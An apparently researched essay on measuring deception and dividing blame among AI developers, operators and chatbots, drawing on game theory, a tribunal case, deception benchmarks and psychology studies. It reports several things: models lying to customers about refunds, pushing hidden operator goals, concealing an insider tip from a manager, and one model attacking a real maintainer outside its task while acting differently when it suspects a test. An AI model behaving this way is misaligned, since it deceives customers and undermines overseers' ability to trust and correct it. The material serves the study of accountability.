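The example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

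A weak signaller that retreats is attacked and gets 1. If it defends, the opponent thinks it is strong and does not attack, so the signaller gets 2. If the opponent had been certain not to attack, the weak signaller would have preferred to retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, since the opponent would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, so it deceives the opponent.

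For the returns policy, we add a variable for the customer's decision to buy. The retailer wrote the instruction so that she would buy. She believes the limit is 90 days, and would have acted differently if she had known the real limit. The retailer refuses returns after 30 days, so it does not act as though the limit were 90. It meets all three conditions and therefore deceives her, even though it never spoke to her.

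A chatbot can easily meet the third condition. If it says 90 days regardless of the limit in its documents, it does not respond to the real limit, so by this definition it does not believe its claim. The verdict then depends on whether it intended to influence her purchase. If a chatbot misread a policy document and would have said 30 days after reading it correctly, it does believe its claim, so its statement is an error. An assessor can therefore tell error from deception without finding a probability such as 0.1.

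Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents in two small games, with a program that rejected any deceptive strategy. The agents learned the best honest strategy in both. The program had to check every possible setting of the game, which is feasible when there are only a handful. They expect that larger problems may need sampling instead, and checking a chatbot's possible conversations certainly would.

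### What a model ought to have believed

An assessor can judge a model by what it should have believed, without determining what it does believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this for the doctor who did not read the warnings. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin do it for AI systems that pass difficult cases to a human, judging each system by the beliefs a responsible AI would have. These beliefs always include the possibility that asking a human would help.

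They illustrate the idea with a dataset of 5,863 chest X-rays. A weak image classifier looked for pneumonia and referred uncertain cases to a stronger classifier, which stood in for the doctor, so no human took part. They sorted the errors by whether the stronger classifier would have made the same mistake and whether the weak one had referred the case.

| Would the "doctor" also have been wrong? | Did the AI ask for help? | Errors | Who is responsible |
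|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| No | No | 73 | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |

The 83 errors in the middle row are the controversial ones, because asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the AI responsible anyway, arguing that it should have allowed for the chance that a human would do better. A causal argument also supports this verdict. These errors have the same structure as the backup case, with the AI's answer in place of the instruction and the doctor's answer in place of the trained habit. The AI produced the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor would have produced it only if the AI had asked.

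For the chatbot, the standard would replace its 0.1 with a better estimate. If a well-calibrated model that had never seen the shop's policy would have given the 90-day claim a 0.6 chance of being false, the chatbot's blameworthiness rises to 0.6. The doctor could have read the warnings, and a chatbot that can open the shop's returns page but doesn't is in a similar position. "Ought to have believed" means less for a chatbot without access to the page, which could not have improved its estimate of the limit and whose overconfidence came from its training. The developer could have corrected the overconfidence and the retailer could have supplied the policy, so the criticism applies to them. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin partly allow for this by naming the designer alongside the AI, but they give no rule for dividing responsibility between the two.

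### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* quotes the tribunal as saying that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

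Rivers, writing for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Hong and Foster report in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that the chatbot's reply had also directed Moffatt to the page with the correct rule. Rivers did not accept this as a defence, because the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

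This reasoning does not require the chatbot to have options, beliefs or intentions. Rivers treated it as a source of information that the airline had chosen to offer its customers, much as the causal models treat the statement S as an event. Negligent misrepresentation does not require an intention to deceive either, so the airline's carelessness was enough.

Air Canada would still have been liable if it had shown that the chatbot was an agent. A human employee who gave Moffatt the same answer would have had her own options and beliefs, and Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained why it should escape liability for what its representatives told customers.

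## Measuring what training, instructions and sampling contribute to a false statement

Every score for the chatbot depends on the equation for S, which the running example assumes but which someone would have to find out for a real chatbot. The tribunal in Moffatt's case never learned what kind of system had answered him, so it could not have said whether the answer came from instructions, training or chance in sampling. An assessor with access to the model and its instructions can learn more by running experiments, and researchers published several suitable ones in 2026.

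### Estimating the equation for S

A chatbot's words are partly random, so instead of a fixed 0 or 1, the assessor estimates p(T, I), the probability of the false statement given training T and instruction I. The assessor asks the same question many times under each of the four combinations of T and I and calculates the fraction of answers that are false. The three cases in the running example would give these results.

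| Case | p(0, 0) | p(1, 0) | p(0, 1) | p(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either-enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing one factor at a time from what actually happened amounts to the but-for test. This test finds no effect in the either-enough case, so the assessor also needs p(0, 0), the result with both factors changed. The either-enough and backup cases give identical counts, so to tell them apart the assessor needs evidence about which route inside the system led to the false statement.

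Changing the instruction is easy, because the assessor only has to edit some text. Changing the training is harder. Another company's model differs in far more than the trait in question, while a retrained copy of the same model differs less, but only people who have the model's parameters can make one. (How to represent training as a variable at all is a separate modelling problem.)

The random choice of words can also contribute to a false statement. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and a separate procedure, the *sampler*, picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. An assessor can repeat the question many times to average out the randomness or, if the model's parameters are public, read the probabilities directly.

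### Chatbots that deny a refund

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest to the returns-policy example. Its test, KnownLieBench, gives 18 models customer-service jobs in eight fields, including retail refunds, airline refunds and debt collection. In 64 of its 112 cases, the customer is entitled to something the company would rather not give. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers count only the cases it gets right, so ignorance can't explain why a model then denies a refund.

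The researchers wrote three versions of the standing instructions. The honest version tells the model to follow the policy accurately. The incentive version adds a private note, such as one saying that cash refunds count against the model's performance, but does not mention lying. The deceptive version tells the model to deny the refund and invent a reason. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model made a false claim. The last two columns cover only customers who started out distrustful, while the honest column averages over three levels of trust.

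| Model | Honest | Incentive | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 | 53.1 | 85.9 |

If we treat Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model with the trait (T = 1) and GPT-5.5 as the one without it, the four probabilities in the honest and deceptive columns are 0, 0.005, 0 and 0.875, which is almost exactly the both-needed case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in about half of its conversations when given only an incentive, so it needed much less from the operator. Across all 18 models, the rate of false claims was 24–25% with the incentive and about 69% with the deceptive instructions.

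The test could hardly have found a case where either cause alone was enough, because every model was given the policy, and the trained habit in the running example is to make up a policy when the model lacks one. The deceptive instructions included a role and sample replies as well as the order to lie, so the 87.5% figure measures their combined effect rather than the effect of the order alone.

Random sampling also affected the results. The researchers ran three models a second time at medium trust and compared the rates field by field. With the deceptive instructions, 22 of 24 rates were the same, and the average difference was 3.1 percentage points. With the incentive, the average difference was 9.0 points. Each rate rests on only eight cases, so one changed conversation moves it by 12.5 points.

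The same researchers also held the instructions fixed and retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public parameters, on its own conversations. Under the incentive, the original model made false claims 51% of the time. Training on conversations in which the customer ended up getting what they were owed cut this to 40%, a fall of 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 18). Training on conversations that ended as the company preferred produced no clear change (52%).

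The 11-point difference isolates the effect of training much better than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 does, because the two versions of Llama differ only in the added training. But the lack of change in the other direction is weak evidence that developers can't train a model to be more dishonest. Only 10% of the original model's conversations had ended as the company preferred, while 49% had ended with the customer getting what was owed, so there were fewer examples to learn from.

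### A sales goal the customer can't see

Operators may want a chatbot to steer customers without lying outright. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an airline customer who is short of money and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no goal in its instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as a reason.

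Jiang and colleagues built this comparison into every scenario. They asked each model the question 20 times without a goal, kept the scenarios in which it clearly preferred one option, and made the other option the operator's goal. The replies without a goal serve as each model's baseline. They tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions and collected 619,600 replies.

The nine models with public parameters pushed the goal option in 13.9% of replies when the instructions contained no goal. One sentence stating the goal raised this share to 54.1%. Offering the model points for success, and asking it to consider what the customer wants and fears, raised the share to 69.3%. Telling it to hide the goal and sound neutral lowered the share to 26.2%. Google's Gemini models pushed a plainly stated goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did not exceed 2.1% under any instructions.

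The same sentence from an operator adds about 40 points in one group of models and almost nothing in another, so any measurement of its effect must specify the model. However, these figures are about pushing an option, and a chatbot can talk a customer into a bad choice without saying anything false.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to work backwards from the reply to the instruction. They trained detectors to tell pushes that came from an operator's goal from pushes that the model made unprompted. Given one reply of each kind, a detector ranked the operator-driven reply higher about 95% of the time when the goal was stated openly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the operator had told the model to hide the goal, this fell to 61% for models with public parameters and 53% for the others. Two people who tried 50 of the hidden-goal items got 56% and 66% right. Training the detectors on several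 styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the 53% to 84%. A customer who has only the transcript often cannot establish whether the variable I was 1, so a court would do better to ask the operator for its instructions.

### Preferring a false answer and happening to give one

Counting replies does not show whether the false answer was the more probable one under the model or a less probable one that the sampler happened to pick. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, directly measured the preference for the false answer in two models with public parameters, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

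He starts with a machine that flips two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time the result looks like a plan to deceive, although nothing in the machine aims to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers make when they read deception off an output:

- **Deferred commitment** is treating a model's later report of a choice, or of its reason, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier.
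- **Selection misattribution** is treating an answer as the model's preference when the sampler picked it against that preference.
- **Utility misattribution** is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it.
- **Emergence misattribution** is treating deceptive behaviour in a new setting as a strategy the model developed by itself, when the prompt or the training may have supplied it.

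One experiment used a guessing game to test for deferred commitment, where a model settles on a choice only when asked to reveal it. Each model read ten numbered options, and the prompt told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt had instead stated the secret choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. The models could therefore retain a choice they had been given, but in the first version they had not made one when they replied "DONE". For the same reason, if a retailer asks its chatbot afterwards why it said 90 days, the chatbot composes an explanation on the spot, which is poor evidence of the cause.

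To test selection, he showed the models a 20-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampler could pick the false answer in only 123 of 480 situations for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those situations, about one answer in five was false. He then had an outside random selector choose the answer independently of the model. It returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models gave the true answer a higher probability in most situations.

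The running example therefore leaves out a cause, the sampler's settings. If a model gives the highest probability to the true limit of 30 days but sometimes outputs 90 because the temperature is set high, whoever chose that setting contributed to the false statement. An analyst could give that choice its own variable alongside T and I, and leave only the random draw in the context.

### Does the manager already know?

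For his main experiments, Shkolnikov rebuilt a simulated stock-trading scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn introduced in 2023. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement, and answering "No" conceals the tip.

Shkolnikov did not let the models answer freely. He compared the probabilities of the concealing and the truthful answer:

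q = P(concealing answer) / (P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer))

The two versions of the prompt differ only in whether Amy has already seen the tip or knows only what Alpha reports about the origin of the trade. The answer has no effect on the money in either version. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 points higher when Amy had not seen the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

Those averages combine effects that depend strongly on how the question is worded. For questions where "Yes" admits the tip, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. For questions where "No" admits it, the effect was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. Shkolnikov warns against quoting either figure without this split.

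The experiment bears on whether a false statement is a reflex, since a reflex should not depend on what the listener knows. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which researchers put a model in closely related situations and see how its behaviour changes. The sentence about Amy changed the preference, but nobody has shown that it did so by changing the model's estimate of what she would believe. A follow-up that varied the description of her records was inconclusive.

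The effect of a profit motive was harder to test. Telling Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when concealment lost them. Qwen's concealment rose by 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing profit, the instruction should have reduced concealment when concealment lost the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not answer his check questions about the payoff rules reliably enough.

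### Supplying a motive or supplying the lie

His last experiment uses three prompts, each containing the one before it, to test how much of the deceptive strategy has to come from the prompt.

| Prompt | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| Role | It is Alpha, a system that manages a portfolio. |
| Objective | It must also preserve the gains, and naming a non-public source would forfeit them. |
| Tactic | It must also present the trade as the result of public analysis and not mention the source. |

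Supplying the tactic along with the objective, rather than the objective alone, raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The difference remained large when the models reasoned in writing before answering. But about 87% of those written passages had already stated the answer, so the final measurement partly recorded whether the model's final answer matched the one it had already written. When Shkolnikov cut each passage off before the answer and measured again, the difference was 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

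A retailer can likewise tell its chatbot that sales matter, or tell it to say 90 days. The rise from about 25% to 69% in KnownLieBench shows the same pattern in what models told customers. The instruction variable, I, should therefore have at least three values: no pressure, a motive, and a ready-made lie.

Shkolnikov leaves open whether models can work out a deceptive tactic by themselves. When a model conceals the tip without a tactic in its prompt, it may have derived the strategy from the objective or reproduced one from its training data. Even when the prompt gives only a role, the training data remain a possible source. He concludes that the origin of a strategy the prompt did not supply is unidentified, and says he knows of no experiment showing that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself.

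This uncertainty matters more for blaming the AI system than for dividing blame between the two companies. Whether the model copied the strategy or worked it out, the developer released a model that could produce it, and the operator didn't write it but may have supplied the motive.

He acknowledges that he did not preregister this experiment and that he settled some analysis rules after data collection had begun. He also notes that the prompts differ in length, because stating a tactic adds words. He interprets only differences in q between conditions and does not treat q as the rate at which a model would deceive anyone.

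### Replaying an incident with different facts

Researchers can also vary the facts of a real incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The testers' choices were therefore among the conditions, and even under them most runs went as intended.

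Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise, so this false belief may have caused its conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a model resumes a long task, it reads a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

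About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5, when asked directly, to say more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

The explicit prohibition lowered the rate by 88 points, while the facts about the maintainer had not lowered it. The researchers tested the prohibition only in combination with the 16 clarifications, so it might work less well alone. In these replays, the AI system's answer to a direct question did not predict its conduct, which also undermines asking a system about its beliefs as a convenient way to estimate them for a blame formula.

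Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported that reasoning. They call their own evidence indirect because they had no access to information about the training.

They also held the set-up fixed and changed the model, using 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an unsanctioned attack in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The improvement at Anthropic may not be due only to better training, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Changing the model changed both its willingness to attack and its ability to spot a test, and the researchers can't tell how much of the drop is due to each.

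Testing a shop's chatbot could go wrong in the same way. If the model detects that the assessor's question is a test, it may give the assessor the true limit but still give customers the false figure of 90 days. Every estimate of p(T, I) would then be too low.

### From measured rates to δ

In the measure of blameworthiness, δ is the amount by which an act raises the probability of an outcome, which for now is the false statement. If a retailer gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the deceptive instructions instead of honest ones, that probability rises from 0.005 to 0.875, so δ is 0.87. With GPT-5.5, the same instructions give a δ of 0.

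That calculation assumes the retailer knows the rates, since δ depends on what the retailer believed or should have believed. A retailer that never tested its model could hardly claim that it expected GPT-5.5 to be as honest as it was. An assessor might instead use the average for all 18 models, which gives a δ of about 0.68 whichever model the retailer used.

The developer's δ also depends on what operators do. Suppose, as before, that 5% of operators write deceptive instructions, and compare releasing a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro with releasing one like GPT-5.5. If the other 95% write honest instructions, the developer's δ is 0.05 × 0.859 + 0.95 × 0.021 = 0.06. If 20% of operators instead tell the model that refunds count against it, and the remaining 75% write honest instructions, δ rises to 0.05 × 0.859 + 0.20 × 0.531 + 0.75 × 0.021 = 0.16, even though the share of operators who write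 deceptive instructions is still 5%.

These values of δ are all for the statement S. The running example assumes that B = S, but real customers sometimes check. The simulated customers in KnownLieBench could look up the policy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had deceptive instructions, distrustful customers caught about 95% of its false claims, so a false claim went undetected in about 5% of all conversations. Trusting customers caught about 73%, so a false claim went undetected in 23% of all conversations. The retailer's δ for an undetected false claim is therefore about 0.05 with distrustful customers and 0.23 with trusting ones, far below 0.87.

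Even these figures may not hold for people, because another language model played the customer, and people don't always believe a claim they fail to detect. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether customers follow the advice either, but they cite a study with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it manipulated.

Shkolnikov's figures are an even less direct measure of δ. Suppose that supplying the tactic raises q by 48 points, from 0.01 to 0.49. At temperature 0, the model would still give the truthful answer rather than the concealing one every time, so the instruction would have no effect on what it says. If q rose from 0.30 to 0.78 instead, the answer would always change from truthful to concealing. The same 48-point rise can therefore mean a δ of 0 or 1. The ratio also covers only the two replies it compares. If the concealing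 answer has a probability of 0.0003 and the truthful one 0.0001, q is 0.75, yet the model will almost always say something else. And if Amy has already seen the tip, a denial can't make her believe there was none, however high q is.

Reliable rates would determine δ but not what caused the false statement in one conversation. Suppose a retailer gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the deceptive instructions, it lied to a customer, and we want to know whether it would have lied with only the incentive. Out of 100 conversations, it lies in about 86 with the deceptive instructions and in about 53 with only the incentive. At least 33 of the 86 lies would not have happened with only the incentive. The number can't exceed 47, because the model lies in all but 47 conversations with only the incentive. So the probability that this customer would have heard the truth is somewhere between 38% and 55%, and more trials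 of the same kind would not narrow the range.

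## How people divide blame among developers, users and AI

An assessor who knows exactly what training and instructions contributed to a false statement still has to choose a measure of responsibility. One way to judge a measure is to compare its scores with people's judgments of cases where several parties cause harm together. Psychologists first did this with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility in 2010, and in more recent experiments researchers ask people about developers, users and AI systems.

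### Blame in team games

In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 people counted triangles in diagrams, each on a team with three computer players. In one version the team won if any player got the right answer, in another every player had to come close, and in a third the players' errors were added up. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result. The degree of responsibility had a median correlation of 0.61 with their ratings, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for a rule based only on each player's accuracy.

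These results left open a simpler explanation, that people split a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested this in *Finding fault* with a team that wins only if C succeeds, D succeeds, and at least one of A and B succeeds. Students rated A's blame at 4.46 on a seven-point scale when only B succeeded, and at 5.43 when only C succeeded. Three players failed both times, so an equal split would have given A the same blame. The degree of responsibility predicts the right order, because one other player's result must change to make A decisive when only C succeeded, but three must change when only B succeeded.

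Two of its other predictions failed. A's score is higher when C succeeds (1/2) than when everyone fails (1/3), but students' ratings of A were not higher. When everyone failed, students blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four have the same score.

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) added *criticality* to their model of responsibility. Criticality is how important a player's success seems before anyone plays. A player the team cannot do without has a criticality of 1, and players who can replace one another split that value. In an experiment with 40 people, adding criticality raised the correlation between the model's predictions and participants' ratings from 0.77 to 0.90, although the researchers fitted the weight of criticality to those same ratings.

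Criticality could reverse the order of the scores in the chatbot example. Suppose the developer and the retailer are a team that "wins" if the customer is correctly informed. In the both-needed case, the team wins if either company behaves well, while in the either-enough case both must. When all the players failed, participants held a player more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough. They did so even with four players, where a player's degree of responsibility is 1/4 if everyone had to succeed and 1 if one success was enough. If people judge companies the same way, they will hold the developer and the retailer more responsible in the either-enough case, where Chockler and Halpern's scores are lower. Ranking causes by how close they are to being sufficient gives the same order as the participants' judgments.

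How unusual an act was also affects whom people hold responsible. Kirfel and Lagnado found that people tend to hold the typical agent responsible when either act is enough for the outcome, and the atypical agent when both acts are needed. The degree of responsibility can't reproduce this finding because it gives both agents the same score, but the degree of blame can. With the beliefs used earlier, the degree of blame is higher for the developer when either act is enough and higher for the operator when both are needed.

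### A bank hack with three degrees of AI autonomy

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies using stories about the hacking of a bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well it could foresee the harm. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. The "user" in these stories gives the AI its instructions, so he resembles the operator in the chatbot example more than the misled customer.

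In Study 1, 50 people read that a user asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. They rated the AI higher than the user for both causality (80 vs. 42) and blame (78 vs. 45). In Study 2, about 160 people each read one of three versions. The user either ordered the hacking, asked only for money as before, or mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, after which the AI set itself the goal of getting money.

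| Version | User: causality | User: blame | AI: causality | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| User asks for money | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| AI sets its own goal | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |

Letting the AI choose its method made a large difference, but letting it choose its goal as well made almost none.

When the user ordered the hacking, the losses depended on both the user and the AI, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants agreed that the losses depended on both, on average rating their likelihood at 24 without the user and 22 without the AI. Yet they rated the user 20 points higher than the AI for causality and 39 points higher for blame, so they were evidently judging more than whether the outcome depended on each party. The preference for blaming whoever made the decision also appears in cases without AI. In *Allocating moral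 responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants held a company that made decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it.

The degree of blame fits participants' ratings better. If both parties are needed, the user's degree of blame is the probability he gave, or should have given, to the AI hacking the bank. Participants rated how well he could foresee the harm at 81, 42 and 41 in the three versions, close to their blame ratings of 87, 50 and 49. The AI's blame also rose with how well it could foresee the harm. But these results only weakly support the measure, because someone who already blames the user may conclude that he should have seen the harm coming.

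### Swapping the human and the AI

In Study 3, which had 160 participants, the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Studies 2 and 3 together provide causality ratings for a human and an AI in each role.

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out the order | 84 | 62 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Decides to hack and does it | 93 | 80 |

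Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. A measure based only on the equations cannot produce this result, because swapping the human and the AI does not change the equations. The difference would have to come from what each party believed or could have done instead. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. On the group measure, an AI that could not refuse would get no blame. Participants gave the AI that followed the order a blame rating of 47, compared with 87 for the human who did the same, so they seem to treat the ability to refuse as a matter of degree. The wording may also have contributed, since the order came from a "malicious" user in the original version and a "rogue" AI in the swapped one.

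*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four studies with 1,801 participants in total. In the story, a two-member team at a bank made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible (out of 100) when the teammate was an AI instead of another human, even when they imagined being that human. The effect appeared to arise because participants saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers did not preregister the studies.

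### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

Study 4 added the AI's developer, and Study 5 split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Each study had about 160 participants. The table gives causality and then blame for the version in which the user asked only for money.

| Party | User and AI only | Developer added | AI split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
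| User | 51 / 50 | 38 / 36 | 25 / 28 |
| AI | 80 / 74 | 73 / 68 | – |
| Language model | – | – | 69 / 70 |
| Tool | – | – | 78 / 79 |
| Developer | – | 82 / 82 | – |

Adding the developer significantly lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. The difference between the two falls was not significant, so the user's ratings may not have fallen more than the AI's. The new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which one would expect to raise his blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, adding the developer (who scored 78 for causality) did not significantly reduce the user's causality or blame.

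If the harm needed all three parties, the user's degree of responsibility is 1 whether or not the story mentions the developer, but his Shapley share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 once the developer counts as someone who could have prevented the harm. Participants lowered his blame by about a quarter, which is closer to the one-third drop in his Shapley share than to no change. The AI's Shapley share also falls by a third, but participants lowered its blame by only 7%. Total blame rose from 123 to 187, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount.

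Carro and Lagnado suggest that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans. Study 5 counts against this, because it split the AI into two parts without adding a human, and the user's causality rating fell even further, to 25. The AI's rating changed much less. The paper reports a fall from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the two parts average about 74. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI left the user's ratings essentially unchanged. People may therefore be more willing to shift blame away from someone who did not ask for the harm.

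### When the shares must add up to 100

Participants in those studies could give every party a high score. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. Each participant judged two of four cases, which included a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of business data. Of the 190 who passed a check on both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one.

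The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

In 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, the company did not take over all of the AI's share. This is partly expected, because spreading the AI's share in proportion to the other parties' existing shares raises everyone's share. But in 26 of the 95 divisions where this comparison was possible, the victim's or the user's share rose by more than a proportional split would raise it. In the chatbot example, the Shapley value does spread the AI's share proportionally, since the two companies' shares are equal with or without the AI.

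The jurors also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to. With the AI removed, a party with more of these features got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs. But parties with identical features got shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Under the symmetry axiom, agents in the same position get equal shares. Either the jurors did not follow this axiom, or a few yes-or-no answers are too coarse to show that two parties were in the same position.

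### Are people wrong, or are the measures?

Some of these judgments look like mistakes. Describing an AI as two components should not halve the causal role of the person who gave it a task. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more if an autonomous machine has a manual mode, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure excludes options that the agent could not have taken, which is sensible.

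Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* examines whether people blame an AI more if it seems to have a human-like mind. Some participants read about an AI with a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that people who saw the AI as more human-like blamed it more, and tended to blame the company less when they had to distribute the blame. A retailer might therefore reduce its own blame by making its chatbot seem more human, and a measure of responsibility should not reproduce this effect.

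In other cases the measures seem to be wrong. It is reasonable to blame a user who orders a theft more than the AI that carries it out, but Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't reflect this because it leaves out intentions. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a measure that jurors find absurd would be of little use in court.

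Researchers designed the definitions behind the measures to match ordinary intuitions about stories such as that of Suzy and Billy, so defenders of the measures can't dismiss those intuitions altogether. Lagnado and colleagues acknowledge a criticism by Clark Glymour and others that such intuitions come from a very small subset of possible causal structures. They conclude that psychologists should look for general principles and allow for differences between people, instead of seeking necessary and sufficient conditions for causation.

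A practical test is whether people would defend a difference in their judgments once someone pointed it out. Many would defend blaming the user more for ordering a theft, but few would defend blaming a company less because its chatbot has a hobby. Carro and Lagnado's participants each read only one version of the story, so they never had to compare them. The effect of criticality is harder to classify, because people could reasonably argue that failing is worse when everyone was relying on you or that it is worse when you alone could have saved the situation.

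In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion piece in *PNAS*, Killoran and Park (2026) propose using public blame as evidence of what went wrong. They argue that an AI cannot be responsible, because it lacks the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, but that people's complaints about it are still informative. If people say they don't know how the system works, its makers may have explained it badly. If they say they could not overrule it, the organisation may have given it too much authority. If they call its behaviour unethical, its design, training or deployment may have allowed something that society does not accept. Killoran and Park do not test whether such complaints identify the right failure, and the jurors who shifted the AI's fault to the victim are a reason to be cautious about assuming that they do.

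People who ask a language model to assign blame must also choose whether it should match human judgment or correct it. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to shell, and the platoon leader picks the one he knows has workers inside. The models partly agreed with human judgments, and larger models agreed more. The human judgments came from two psychology experts, who gave the same answer about 87% of the time. The researchers kept only the questions on which the experts agreed, so the test leaves out the most disputed cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

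## Where the measures break down: variables, boundaries and training

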